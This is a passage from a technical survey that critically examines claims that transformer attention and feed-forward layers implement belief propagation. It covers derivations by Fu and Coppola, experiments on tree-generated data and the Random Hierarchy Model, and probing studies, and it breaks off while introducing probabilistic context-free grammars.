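Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Potential of Probabilistic Transformer for Time Series Modeling*, apply the model to forecasting several related quantities at once, such as the readings of many electricity meters. They cut each series into short patches and give each patch of each series a hidden label. A head variable can point to another patch of the same series or to the patch at the same position in another series. The two kinds of link have separate tables but share one softmax, so more weight on one kind leaves less for the other. The model includes the global topics and damping.

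Xiong and colleagues describe the equivalence between a transformer layer and mean-field inference as mathematically exact. Wu and Tu's 2023 derivation doesn't support a claim that strong. They described a resemblance and listed the differences.

The model is a decent forecaster. On each of seven standard datasets, its squared error was lower than that of two established methods and higher than that of three others. Its error exceeded the best competitor's by between 6% and 16%.

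In a more relevant experiment, Xiong and colleagues edited the graph. They generated three pairs of series, with one series in each pair following the other after a delay of eight steps, and then deleted all the links between different pairs. Because the model's graph is explicit, they only had to set some attention scores to minus infinity. The forecasts got neither better nor worse, whether the model had 150 training examples or 15,000. Xiong and colleagues infer that attention had already concentrated on the correct pairs. If so, attention followed the edges of the true graph, as the hypothesis predicts. But the error would also stay the same if messages between series had little influence on the forecasts. Measuring the attention weights would be a more direct test.

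When they instead added true information to the graph, such as the known delay between paired series, the forecasts improved, most of all with 150 examples. So changes to the graph have the kind of effect one would expect from an inference procedure. But the model was designed to run that procedure, so the experiment doesn't show what a network without this design would learn.

### Max-product belief propagation on a complete graph

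Fu's derivation is closer to the hypothesis because it starts from loopy BP. In Fu's model, a hidden root cause produces a hierarchy of hidden variables, which produces one hidden vector Z_i behind each token. The shape of the hierarchy is unknown and differs from text to text, so Fu sums it out. This leaves factors that can connect many of the Z_i at once. Fu assumes that products of pairwise factors approximate them well enough, and arrives at a complete graph with a table for every pair of tokens.

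Fu then assumes that transformer encoders implicitly do inference on graphs of this kind. That is most of what we want to establish, so the derivation can't be evidence for it. We can still use the derivation to check whether the formulas for attention and BP agree under that assumption.

In max-product BP, the message from j to i is

$$m_{j\to i}(z_i)=\max_{z_j}\Big[\phi_{ji}(z_j,z_i)\prod_{k\in N(j)\setminus i}m_{k\to j}(z_j)\Big]$$

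where N(j) includes j itself, whose "message" is the evidence from its own token. The log belief at i is the sum of the incoming log messages. A transformer has only one vector per position, so Fu supposes that this vector is the peak of the belief, the single most probable value of Z_i.

Finding the peak of a sum of arbitrary functions is hard. Fu therefore replaces each log message by a parabola around its own peak, written ẑ_{j→i}:

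$$\log m_{j\to i}(z)\approx\text{const}-\tfrac12\,(z-\hat z_{j\to i})^{\top}H_{j\to i}\,(z-\hat z_{j\to i})$$

This is the second-order Taylor expansion. It has no linear term because the slope at a peak is zero. The matrix H measures how sharp the peak is in each direction. Setting the slope of the sum to zero gives

$$\hat z_i=\Big(\sum_j H_{j\to i}\Big)^{-1}\sum_j H_{j\to i}\,\hat z_{j\to i}$$

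which is an average of the messages' peaks with sharper messages counting for more. Next, Fu assumes that every message is isotropic, meaning equally sharp in all directions. Each matrix H then reduces to a single number α, and the formula becomes

$$\hat z_i=\frac{\sum_j\alpha_{ji}\,\hat z_{j\to i}}{\sum_j\alpha_{ji}}$$

This is attention if α_ji = exp(q_i·k_j) and ẑ_{j→i} = W_v ẑ_j. The algebra up to this point is correct, but the assumptions are too restrictive.

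The parabola is exact when messages are Gaussian. It fails when a message has several peaks, as a message about an ambiguous word probably would. Suppose a word has two possible meanings, located at −1 and +1. One message assigns probability 0.6 to +1 and 0.4 to −1, and another assigns 0.1 to +1 and 0.9 to −1. Multiplying the messages favours −1 by six to one. But if their highest peaks are equally sharp, averaging those peaks gives 0, a value to which both messages assign zero probability.

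Isotropy is also restrictive because a single number can't represent different levels of certainty about different features. For example, a verb may make it nearly certain that its subject is plural but reveal little else about the subject. Several attention heads could each supply a number, though Fu derives only one head.

Fu's choice of α raises a different problem. The sharpness of a message in BP depends on the sender and the link, but in attention it also depends on the receiver, through the query. Fu answers that the weight also encodes how strongly the two tokens are connected, so the network infers the graph along with the hidden variables. This is reasonable, but each layer computes new queries and keys, so the graph changes from one round to the next. Tokens also lose their original evidence. BP multiplies it in again at every round, whereas attention uses the token's current vector,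 which already contains messages from other tokens.

### What happens to the exclusion rule

Fu's first formula follows the rule against echoing messages, since its product leaves out i, but the last formula does not. There, the value vector W_v ẑ_j is the same for every receiver, and ẑ_j is the peak of j's whole belief, including whatever i contributed to it. A receiver could in principle subtract its own contribution afterwards, as the children do in Pearl's version of BP, but Fu's equations don't include this step.

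A small Gaussian example with two unknown numbers shows the consequences. Evidence pulls the first towards 0 and the second towards 1, and a link pulls them towards each other, all with sharpness 1. The most probable values are 1/3 and 2/3. Under BP, the message to the first number leaves out that number's own influence, so it peaks at 1. Its sharpness is 1/2 because it passes through the link. Averaging 0 with weight 1 and 1 with weight 1/2 gives the correct value, 1/3, after a single round. If each message instead carries the peak of the sender's whole belief, with the same weight of 1/2, the pair settles at 0.25 and 0.75.

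Sending whole beliefs gives the right answer if the weight is the sharpness of the link, which is 1. Each number then repeatedly moves to the midpoint between its own evidence and the other's current value, and the two settle at 1/3 and 2/3. But this procedure is mean-field inference, which finds the correct peaks in Gaussian models. Fu's final formula is thus closer to mean-field inference than to loopy BP, where the derivation started. Wu and Tu reached much the same result by starting from mean-field inference.

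Fu adds expectation–maximisation to explain why the layers have different weights. Fu treats running a layer as updating the hidden variables, and moving to the next layer's weights as re-estimating the parameters. But in Fu's formula, the new parameters are those that best explain the correct answer y together with the hidden variables. When a trained network makes a prediction, y is unknown and the weights of every layer are already fixed. The derivation also doesn't give the ordinary feed-forward block a role in BP.

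In the main test, Fu looked for the hidden hierarchy in four pretrained encoders, including a RoBERTa model for tweet sentiment and an embedding model from the Qwen3 family. Fu took the last layer's token vectors for movie reviews and tweets, computed the cosine similarity of every pair, and merged the most similar tokens step by step into a tree. Parts of compounds such as "like-minded" merged early, and some pronouns landed next to the words they referred to. The special class token, which some of these models use to classify a whole text, merged last, and Fu takes it to be the root cause.

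This tests very little of the theory. The clustering procedure turns any table of similarities into a tree, even a random one. Related words get similar vectors in many kinds of language model, whether or not the model passes messages. A class token isn't a word, so it would probably be an outlier under any theory. The test also uses only the last layer, while the theory is about how each layer computes the next. Fu proposes a better experiment, which is to train transformers on data from known graphs and compare their attention maps with those graphs.

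(A second experiment compares ordinary linear layers with layers that generate their weights from the input. The latter did better at separating mixtures of Gaussian clouds. This concerns a design idea that Fu draws from expectation–maximisation, and it doesn't involve BP.)

### A factor graph for any weights

Coppola's derivation, for transformers with sigmoid feed-forward blocks, is the boldest of the three. Coppola wrote the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. This section therefore assumes the proofs are correct and focuses on what they state.

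The main theorem constructs a graph from the transformer. Each token position becomes a variable, and its belief is the number that the token currently holds in the relevant entry of the residual stream. Attention weights become the edges. The feed-forward weights become the factors, and they have three parameters each: w₀ and w₁ for the influence of two neighbours, and b for a prior bias. In log-odds form (the log-odds, or logit, of a probability m is log(m/(1−m)), and the sigmoid σ turns it back into m), the update of a belief is

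$$m'=\sigma\big(w_0\,\mathrm{logit}(m_0)+w_1\,\mathrm{logit}(m_1)+b\big)$$

Coppola then proves that one pass through a layer equals one round of weighted BP on this graph. Coppola calls the proof "definitional". The two computations are the same because Coppola defined the graph to make them so.

Coppola anticipates the obvious objection that this makes the theorem trivial, and replies that its content lies in showing that the transformer's parts match those of an inference algorithm, although nobody designed the transformer as one. Attention gathers the neighbours' beliefs, the residual stream holds them side by side, and the sigmoid block combines them exactly as a factor does in belief propagation.

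This reply is fair if the meaning of "BP" was fixed beforehand. Discovering that an existing machine carries out a known algorithm can be important, even if checking it takes one line. The reply therefore depends on how closely Coppola's rounds match the sum-product updates. One difference is that the edges are attention weights, which depend on the input and change between layers. A network with L layers therefore runs one round on each of L graphs, while BP runs all L rounds on the same graph.

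### Log-odds, whole beliefs and activations

Coppola gives an example in which attention copies two beliefs, 0.8 and 0.4, into the residual stream of a third token. With w₀ = w₁ = 1 and b = 0, the feed-forward block should then combine them into

$$\frac{0.8\times0.4}{0.8\times0.4+0.2\times0.6}=0.727$$

Two independent pieces of evidence about a yes-or-no question with even prior odds, expressed as beliefs of 0.8 and 0.4, correctly combine to σ(logit 0.8 + logit 0.4) ≈ 0.727. But the feed-forward block in this example receives the raw beliefs, not their logits. An ordinary sigmoid unit applies σ to a weighted sum of its inputs, so with weights of 1 and no bias it gives σ(0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 0.769. For two uninformative beliefs of 0.5, it gives 0.731 instead of 0.5.

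Getting the right answer requires first converting the beliefs into log-odds, which no linear map can do. If the residual stream already held log-odds, one layer would work, but its output would be a probability, and the next layer would need log-odds again. A wide feed-forward block can approximate the conversion. However, Coppola's theorem states an exact identity for a block with the conversion built in, and the blocks in actual transformers don't include that conversion.

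The exchange of whole beliefs is a more serious departure. In Coppola's encoding, each node of the graph is a token with a single entry for its belief, and all its neighbours read that same entry. Suppose three propositions form a chain and are always true or false together, and evidence holds the first at 0.8. The correct belief is then 0.8 for all three. Under the update above, with 0.5 standing in for a missing neighbour, the second proposition reaches 0.8 in the first round and the third reaches it in the second. In the third round, the second proposition reads 0.8 from both sides and rises to 0.94. This counts the same evidence twice, because the third proposition's 0.8 came from the second.

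This echo occurs on a tree, where BP is supposed to be exact. If beliefs flow only from premises to conclusions, nothing is echoed and the update does no harm. But Coppola claims that on trees the beliefs are correct at every node. The argument combines the one-round theorem with the classical proof that BP is exact on trees, and that proof applies to messages that exclude what the recipient sent.

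The theorem depends on the sigmoid, which undoes the logit, so little of it carries over to the activation functions used in practice. Coppola claims only that the widely used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is "compatible" with a probabilistic reading, because its outputs are never negative. Joshi notes that modern transformers tend to use SwiGLU instead. SwiGLU multiplies two transformed copies of its input and can produce negative numbers, so this weaker argument doesn't apply to it.

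### Explicit weights and uniqueness

Two of Coppola's other theorems deal more directly with particular networks. One gives explicit weights for running BP, as Coppola defines it, on any given factor graph. Each node becomes a token with eight entries, which hold its belief, four numbers from a factor table, its type, its own index and a neighbour's index. Two attention heads use the indices to find the node's two neighbours and copy their beliefs. Splitting larger factors into chains of small ones means two heads are always enough, but a factor with k variables multiplies the number of layers by about log₂ k. Such a construction shows that a transformer could run the algorithm, which is the weakest of the four levels of evidence.

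The uniqueness theorem is the converse. If a sigmoid transformer gives exact posteriors for all inputs on such a graph, its weights must be those of BP. Coppola concludes that the network's internal computations, as well as its outputs, are then those of BP. This would let us infer the mechanism from behaviour.

It depends on how few networks the theorem considers. For the feed-forward part, the candidates are the updates with parameters w₀, w₁ and b. Since σ never gives the same output for two different inputs, an exact answer requires

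$$w_0\,\mathrm{logit}(m_0)+w_1\,\mathrm{logit}(m_1)+b=\mathrm{logit}(m_0)+\mathrm{logit}(m_1)$$

for all m₀ and m₁. Setting both to 0.5 makes the logits zero and gives b = 0, and varying one at a time gives w₀ = w₁ = 1. The result is correct, but it only says that one member of a three-parameter family matches a target that belongs to the family. An ordinary feed-forward block has hundreds or thousands of hidden units, and many different settings of them compute the same function. For instance, one can split a unit into two identical ones and halve their output weights. The theorem also requires exact answers on every input. Trained networks give approximate ones, and nothing in it implies that nearly exact answers need nearly the same weights.

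### The trained model

Coppola also trained a small transformer to test whether gradient descent finds BP by itself. The network had two layers, two heads, 32 entries per position and about 5,000 parameters. The training set contained 20,000 random graphs, each with two binary variables connected by one factor. The network learned to output the marginals of both variables from the four entries of the factor table. On 2,000 unseen graphs, its average error was 0.00075, 99.3% lower than the baseline's.

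The network clearly learned the task. But the task is very easy. With two variables and no evidence beyond the table, the marginal of the first one is just

$$p(x_1=1)=\frac{f_{10}+f_{11}}{f_{00}+f_{01}+f_{10}+f_{11}}$$

Belief propagation needs only one round for this, so there is no earlier message to pass on or leave out. Any network that can add four numbers and divide will produce the same output. The network also didn't have to discover the graph or its tables from data, which is the hard part of in-context prediction.

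The experiment compares only outputs, although Coppola presents the result as confirmation that training finds the weights of BP. The network also used ReLU, so the uniqueness theorem doesn't cover it. Coppola acknowledges this elsewhere in the paper, writing that the internal representations of such a network need not correspond to the quantities in the proof.

Coppola also ran loopy BP on 500 random graphs with three to six variables and one or two loops. It converged every time, and its beliefs were very close to the exact marginals, with average errors below 0.004. The experiment didn't involve a transformer, so it is only evidence about whether loopy BP would be a good algorithm for a transformer to run. The graphs were also easy cases for loopy BP, because Coppola drew the table entries at random between 0.1 and 1, which mostly gives weak links. Loopy BP was badly overconfident on the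 earlier triangle, which had strong links.

### Why a reading that fits any weights predicts nothing

Coppola's main theorem holds for random weights as well as trained ones, so we could construct a graph to match whatever we observed. We therefore can't use the theorem to predict what attention will look like after training, which layer will hold which belief, or what will happen if we change an activation.

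The same danger arises in experiments where researchers look for an algorithm inside a network by fitting a map from its activations to the algorithm's variables, then testing the map by patching. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if the map may be arbitrarily complex, it can match any network to any algorithm perfectly under fairly weak conditions. With flexible maps, randomly initialised networks passed over 80% of the patching tests. Near-perfect maps also existed for Pythia language models with random weights on the task of identifying who receives something in a sentence. Restricting the maps to linear ones removes the problem but requires an assumption about how networks store information.

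Scores for how interpretable a network is have a similar weakness. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) examines sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Automated scores for explanations of these features were about as good for random transformers as for trained ones. A description can therefore fit a network's activations well without reflecting anything the network learned.

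A claim about BP can avoid this if researchers choose the graph before looking at the weights. The natural choice is the graph of the process that generated the data, as in the strict form of the hypothesis. Coppola also commits in advance, using an explicit construction to make falsifiable predictions about a transformer that reasons over a known set of facts and rules. Its heads should have query and key matrices that match a single index and value matrices that copy one entry into another, and its feed-forward weights should add log-odds. A network with random weights would almost certainly fail such a test, so a trained network that passed it would have learned something specific.

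## Masked-symbol prediction on sequences generated by a fixed tree

On a tree, BP is exact, and filling in a missing symbol requires messages in both directions. Garnier-Brun and colleagues generated sequences from a tree of known shape and trained ordinary transformer encoders on them. They then compared the networks with the BP oracle, which is exact BP with the true rules. They fixed the graph before they looked at any network, so a match can't come from fitting a graph to the weights.

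### The tree and its rules

The tree is binary and has four levels below the root, which gives 16 leaves. Each node holds one of four symbols. A node with symbol a produces the children b and c with probability M_abc, and the same table M (the transition tensor) applies at every node. The network receives only the leaves as input, and the 15 nodes above them are hidden.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues drew one random table and used it for nearly all their experiments. Root classification gave similar results with other random tables. Four symbols form 16 ordered pairs, and each parent symbol can produce four of them, with unequal probabilities. Each pair has only one possible parent, so anyone who knows M and sees all the leaves can determine every hidden symbol with certainty.

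Each of the 16 possible pairs of symbols belongs to a parent, so all 4^16 (about 4.3 billion) sequences of 16 symbols can occur. The training sets for masked prediction held 2^17 or 2^18 sequences, at most 262,144, so memorising whole sequences would help little.

The networks had four layers with a single attention head each. In one task, root classification, they learned to identify the root's symbol. In the other, masked-symbol prediction, one leaf was missing and the network gave a probability for each of the four symbols. Even BP's most likely symbol is often wrong in this task, because each parent's pair of child symbols is drawn at random from the pairs it can produce.

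### BP on a tree with four leaves

A smaller tree is enough to show both passes. It has a root, a left and a right node below it, and four leaves. There are two symbols, A and B, and the root is equally likely to be either. A parent with symbol A produces the children AA or BB with probability 0.5 each. A parent with symbol B produces AB with probability 0.9 and BA with probability 0.1. Suppose the leaves are ?BAA, with the first one masked.

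The upward pass starts at the leaves. Only A produces AA, so the right node must be A. The left node could be A, which produces BB with probability 0.5, or B, which produces AB with probability 0.9, so its upward message is (0.5, 0.9). If the root is A, it must have produced AA, with weight 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and if it is B, it must have produced BA, with weight 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Normalizing these weights gives a belief of 0.25/0.34 = 0.735 that the root is A.

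The downward message to the left node excludes the message that node sent up, so the only evidence it carries is that the right node is A. Either root A produced AA, making the left node A, or root B produced BA, making the left node B. The first case is five times as likely, so the message assigns probability 0.833 to A and 0.167 to B. The masked leaf is A if the left node is B and produced AB, with weight 0.167 × 0.9 = 0.15. It is B if the left node is A and produced BB, with weight 0.833 × 0.5 = 0.417. The probability of A is therefore 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.417) = 0.265. Comparing the two complete sequences gives the same answer, since ABAA has probability 0.0225 and BBAA has 0.0625.

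This task depends on the exclusion rule, unlike next-symbol prediction on a chain. If the left node passed its whole belief down to the leaf, the second leaf's B would count twice and the answer would be 0.393.

### Filtering out the upper levels

Garnier-Brun and colleagues also generated data with less structure, using a filtering parameter k that removes the hierarchy above level k, counting down from the root. They draw the 2^k nodes at that level independently given the root, each with the same probabilities as in the full tree, and apply the usual rules below them. The tree is complete when k = 0, and the leaves are independent given the root when k = 4. For values in between, strong correlations remain only within blocks of 2^(4−k) leaves.

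Each k has its own exact algorithm, BP_k, and these algorithms can give very different predictions. For ?BAA, BP_0 predicts that the masked leaf is B, while BP_1 and BP_2 predict A. With k = 1, the right node's A still makes A the likely root, with probability 0.833, but the left node no longer has to form an allowed pair with the right node. The left node is now A with probability 0.567, and the probability that the masked leaf is A rises to 0.579. With k = 2, that probability is 0.651.

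### Matching BP's errors

With enough data, the networks approached the accuracy of the matching BP algorithm on both tasks and at every level of filtering. The probabilities they assigned to each possible symbol were also close to BP's. Garnier-Brun and colleagues find this calibration striking because each training example supplies only the correct symbol, not the exact probabilities. But cross-entropy training rewards exact probabilities, so a match on familiar data is weak evidence that the networks implement BP.

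Sequences of uniformly random symbols are a more informative test because they are unlike the training data. The transformer's predictions for the masked leaf still correlated strongly with BP's on these sequences, but with more scatter. This suggests that the transformer only approximates BP, and does so best on typical sequences, since BP itself is equally exact on unusual ones.

In the sharpest test of the outputs, the researchers trained networks with one value of k and tested them with another. BP matched to the training data is no longer optimal on the test data, and a network that copies it should make the same errors. For example, a network trained on full small trees should give 0.265 for ?BAA even when the test data come from the k = 1 process, for which the right answer is 0.579. In root classification, the networks' accuracies matched those of BP matched to the training data,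 whether they were trained on filtered data and tested on full data or the reverse. In masked prediction, networks trained on the full tree also fell to BP_0's accuracy on filtered data.

Training directly rewards accuracy, but it doesn't reward a particular pattern of errors on another distribution. A network that relied only on neighbouring symbols would make different errors from BP, and one that detected the filtering and adapted to it would make fewer. But other exact methods would make the same errors as BP, so the test can't rule them out.

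### Short-range correlations first

Garnier-Brun and colleagues also used the BP_k algorithms to follow learning. During training on the full tree, they measured how far the network's predictions were from those of each BP_k. At first the closest match was BP_4, which uses only the correlation between each leaf and the root. The closest match then moved step by step to BP_0. On the small tree, the same progression would change the prediction for ?BAA from 0.651 to 0.579 and then to 0.265. Masked prediction took about a thousand passes through the data, compared with about ten for root classification.

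In root classification, accuracy on heavily filtered test data rose early in training, then fell as the network began to rely on long-range correlations that those data lack.

Work on the Random Hierarchy Model (RHM) explains this order. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) defines the RHM as a fixed tree of depth L in which every node has s children. Each level has v symbols, and each symbol has m equally likely rules for producing its children. The rules are random, differ between levels, and never give two parents the same string of children. Since the rules are equally likely, correlations arise only because some strings never occur. Only a fraction f = m/v^(s−1) of all strings of s symbols is allowed. In Garnier-Brun and colleagues' data, every pair is allowed and the correlations come from unequal probabilities.

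A learner can discover hidden symbols in RHM data without ever seeing them. Strings with the same parent have the same statistical relation to the rest of the sequence, so the learner can group strings that predict the last token in the same way. To do this it must distinguish real correlations from the noise of a finite sample. For a group of leaves that joins the last token's branch ℓ levels above that token's parent, the typical squared correlation and the squared noise with P training sequences are

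$$\frac{1}{v^2m}\cdot\frac{1-f}{v\,m^{2\ell+1}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{v^2m}\cdot\frac{1}{P}$$

The exponent 2ℓ + 1 is the number of links between the group's parent and the last token. The correlation stands out when P exceeds roughly

$$P_\ell=\frac{v\,m^{2\ell+1}}{1-f}$$

so every further level requires m² times as much data. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position. Rules that it learns from nearby strings then carry over to distant ones, and it can correlate the last token with hidden symbols it has already inferred. It should need only m times as much data per level. With 24 symbols, six rules each and pairs of children, the formulas give these thresholds:

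| Levels of hidden symbols inferred | Transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,912 | 6,912 |
| 2 | 248,832 | 41,472 |
| 3 | 8,957,952 | 248,832 |

Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers with these settings to predict the last of 16 tokens. The loss fell in steps with plateaus between them. They used BP to compute the losses of ideal predictors that use only the last one, three, seven or fifteen tokens, and these losses matched the plateaus. Across several settings, the loss of both architectures fell at about the predicted rates. *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers* (2025) also reports that transformers trained on the RHM learn in stages, in which the layers specialise rapidly before a plateau and then refinement.

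This order of learning is not in itself evidence of BP, because a finite-window predictor whose window slowly widened would produce the same plateaus. The quantity of data is more informative. This example has at least 470 billion possible contexts of 15 tokens, and about nine million sequences could never fill a table with an entry for each, so the networks must have used the hierarchy somehow.

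### Attention that follows the tree

Garnier-Brun and colleagues averaged the attention weights of networks trained on masked prediction over 10,000 sequences. With k = 4, where the leaves are linked only through the root, attention was nearly uniform. With k = 3 it concentrated on neighbouring leaves, and as k fell further, blocks of up to about 2^(4−k) leaves appeared. On the full tree, successive layers combined larger and larger blocks, in the same order as BP passes messages up the tree. These patterns fit the prediction that attention follows the edges of the graph, but they don't identify the algorithm, since any method that works out the hidden symbols from the bottom up would need to move information between the same positions.

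The depth results fit the BP account less well. On the full tree, evidence needs four rounds of BP to reach the root, yet encoders with fewer than four layers could reach the best accuracy at root classification. Three layers did about as well as four, and only a single layer made clearly poor use of the data. A layer can evidently do the work of more than one round. Four leaves have only 256 combinations, and the feed-forward block, with 2,048 hidden units, could map all of them directly to a grandparent. In root classification, the final readout also takes input from all 16 positions, so the layers need to do less of the mixing.

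### Reading the hidden ancestors

If each layer moves one level up the tree, a leaf's vector should encode its parent after the first layer, its grandparent after the second, and so on. To test this, Garnier-Brun and colleagues froze a network trained on masked prediction and fitted a separate probe for each combination of layer and ancestor level. Each probe was a two-layer network with 64 hidden units, trained on 16,384 labelled sequences to predict a leaf's ancestor from the vector at that leaf's position. Accuracy was high for ancestors up to the level of the probed layer and declined for those above it.

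A non-linear probe might do some of this work itself. If a position merely held copies of a pair of leaves, the probe would need to learn only a 16-entry table to name the parent. The researchers give three reasons to think the pattern is real:

- Probes with the same design and training data did worse on early layers than on later ones, so the network must contribute something as depth increases.
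- Probes trained only on the first and last positions, then tested on all 16, lost some accuracy but still showed the same order.
- Networks trained on filtered data revealed only the ancestors that their training data contained. With k = 2, for example, the probes recovered ancestors up to two levels above the leaves, even though the test sequences came from the full tree.

The comparison with filtered training is the strongest, because it changes only the network's training and keeps the architecture, probes and test sequences the same. But one other explanation remains possible, because training on filtered data doesn't reward a network for gathering leaves from beyond its own block, and the network's attention maps suggest that it doesn't gather them. The probe results may therefore reflect how many leaves a position has gathered, with the probes computing the ancestor from those leaves.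 This is quite possible for parents but much less so for the root, which depends on all 16 leaves through four layers of rules.

Two studies of the RHM address this worry without using probes. Cagnetta and colleagues changed the input in two ways and measured the effect on the last layer's vectors. Replacing a hidden symbol, along with everything below it, changed the vectors considerably. Keeping the symbol but choosing another of its rules, which changes the leaves below it, hardly changed the vectors once the network had learned that level. If the vectors had held copies of the leaves, they would have changed in both cases.

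Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, trained a five-layer decoder on an RHM of depth five, with 32 leaves. They reversed the regression, predicting the decoder's activations from the symbols at all 63 nodes of the tree. The prediction was a sum of contributions from each node, so copied leaves would have shown up as contributions from leaves. In the first layer, every second position encoded the parent of the pair that had just ended there. In the second, every fourth position encoded a grandparent. Layers three and four followed this pattern less closely. The third already encoded part of a variable expected in the fourth, and some encodings lasted longer than they should have. The rule of one layer per tree level held for the lower half of the tree and only roughly above it.

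Ancestors are also easier to recover than BP messages in general. When the rules are unambiguous and no leaf is missing, an upward message puts all its probability on one symbol, so knowing the ancestor is the same as knowing the message. A network that chose one value for each hidden symbol and kept no probabilities would therefore also pass the probe test. Masking one leaf changes little, because the messages from the neighbouring subtrees that bear on that leaf are still certain. The probabilities enter in the downward half of BP, which the ancestor probes don't cover. The test would be harder if the rules were ambiguous.

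Garnier-Brun and colleagues also didn't alter any activations. Their evidence reaches the third of the four levels for the upward half of BP, but it doesn't show that the network uses the ancestors to predict the masked leaf.

### Architectures with both passes built in

The structure of some convolutional networks matches BP more visibly. Mei (2025), in *U-Nets as Belief Propagation*, constructs a convolutional classifier in which each layer combines the children of every node, as the upward pass does. To remove noise from data, Mei uses a U-net, a convolutional network whose first half shrinks the input and whose second half expands it. The first half computes the upward messages and the second computes the downward ones, using upward messages carried over by long skip connections. The network follows the exclusion rule, since each node subtracts its own earlier message, in logarithmic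 form, from what its parent returns. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart had already pointed out the resemblance between U-nets and BP in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024).

Mei proves that such networks can approximate BP, and that the amount of data the best-fitting one needs grows only polynomially with the number of leaves. The proof assumes that siblings are independent given their parent, so it doesn't cover the RHM, which chooses sibling pairs jointly. It also applies only to the network with the lowest training error, and doesn't show that gradient descent finds that network. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) does prove that the layers of a deep convolutional network can learn stand-ins for the rules of successive RHM levels from inputs and labels alone.

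### Fitting two passes into one climb

A transformer encoder has no separate expanding half, and Garnier-Brun and colleagues' networks had only half as many layers as BP needs rounds. But their hand-built encoder completes the whole calculation during the upward pass.

In the construction, each position stores its leaf's route from the root as a list of left and right turns. At layer m, queries and keys compare these routes so that a leaf attends only to the subtree beside its own ancestor. Except for any masked ones, the leaves of that subtree all carry the same upward message, and attention averages their copies. A leaf never receives its own subtree's message back, so the exclusion rule holds. The feed-forward block then combines the two subtrees' messages into the message for the next ancestor up. This requires multiplying pairs of numbers, which the block can do using the identity xy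 = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2, with ReLU units approximating the squares.

The downward messages depend on evidence that hasn't yet reached the top, so the construction prepares an answer for every symbol that the ancestor might turn out to have. For a leaf with value x and an ancestor m levels up with symbol a, it stores a table R_m(a, x), and updates it by

$$R_{m+1}(a,x)=\sum_{h,k}M_{ahk}\,R_m(h,x)\,\bar m_m(k)$$

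Here m̄_m is the upward message from the neighbouring subtree. The formula is for a left-hand branch; on a right-hand branch, h and k swap places in M. The table has one entry for each pair of symbols, so it needs memory of order q².

In the ?BAA example, the second leaf's B gives the first table. If the left node is B, the masked leaf is A, with weight 0.9, and if the left node is A, the masked leaf is B, with weight 0.5. The next layer adds the right node's value, A. If the root is B, the masked leaf is A, with weight 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and if the root is A, the masked leaf is B, with weight 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Both roots are equally likely beforehand, so summing over the root gives a probability of 0.09/0.34 = 0.265 that the masked leaf is A, as before, without a separate downward pass.

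Whether this counts as BP depends on how BP is defined. Both procedures multiply the same tables, one for each level between the masked leaf and the root. BP starts at the root and carries a list of q numbers downwards, while the construction starts at the leaf and carries a q-by-q table upwards, which takes more memory and multiplication. The upward messages are exactly BP's, but the downward message to an inner node never appears in any layer. It would be fair to call the construction exact inference with half of BP's messages. A researcher who looked only for the standard downward messages would wrongly conclude that such a network wasn't doing exact inference.

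*Transformer-Based Masked Diffusion Models Provably Learn Distributions with Latent Structure* makes a similar trade for trees in which every token has its own hidden state. Besides the level-by-level construction described earlier, it gives one that repeatedly contracts the tree. The depth of this second construction grows only polylogarithmically with the sequence length, even if the tree is a long chain, but its size includes a term that grows with the cube of the number of hidden states instead of the square.

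Garnier-Brun and colleagues say that their construction isn't an exact explanation of what their trained networks compute, because it relies on conveniences that training didn't impose, such as keeping position and content in separate entries. They probed for ancestors but not for the tables R_m, so they have no direct evidence that the trained networks implement the part of the construction that replaces the downward pass.

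### What trained decoders do with the downward pass

Doshi and colleagues also looked for the downward messages, using decoders. Their data come from two artificial languages, each an RHM with four levels. The languages share the upper rules but have different symbols and rules at the lower levels, so a sentence and its translation have the same upper tree. In some training sentences, parts in one language are replaced by their equivalents in the other.

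The researchers fitted linear maps from every layer of trained eight-layer decoders to every layer of an ideal network that holds BP's upward messages and then its downward ones. The errors were small where the theory predicted, and their pattern across all pairs of layers resembled the pattern from mapping the ideal network's layers to one another. Linear maps can compute less on their own than Garnier-Brun and colleagues' probes, and these maps covered both the upward and downward passes. They still show only that the messages can be read from the decoders' layers.

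A second measurement tested whether the downward pass happens step by step. Translations should have the most similar activations in the layers that hold messages about the shared upper tree. If BP goes up and then down, those are the middle layers. If the last layer performs the whole downward pass at once, as in the shortcut by Zhou, Wang and Yang, similarity should peak just before the end. Doshi and colleagues found this late peak without mixed sentences, but with more mixing and enough data it moved to the middle. Mixed sentences require the network to work out which language's rules apply to each part, which the researchers suggest favours an explicit downward pass.

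*How Transformers Represent Hierarchies* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2026) likewise reports that trained decoders closely mirror its construction. Training on data from a single fixed tree therefore seems to favour a compressed version of BP over the full sequence of rounds. The compression depends on knowing in advance which positions belong to which subtree, and a grammar whose trees vary from sentence to sentence doesn't provide that.

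## Masked-word prediction on grammars whose parse tree must be inferred

In the fixed-tree experiments, every position belonged to a known branch, so a network could learn once where to send each message. In natural language, the tree changes from sentence to sentence. In "small car factory", either the factory or the cars may be small, depending on which two words form a phrase. Exact prediction must account for every possible tree.

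### Context-free grammars and the inside-outside algorithm

A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) generates a sentence by starting with a root symbol and repeatedly replacing each symbol with two others or with a word, choosing among rules with fixed probabilities. The symbols it replaces, such as "noun" or "noun phrase", are called nonterminals. "Context-free" means that the choice of rule depends only on the symbol being replaced, not on its neighbours. The replacements form a parse tree, whose probability is the product of the probabilities of the rules used. The probability of a sentence is the sum of the probabilities of all trees that produce it.

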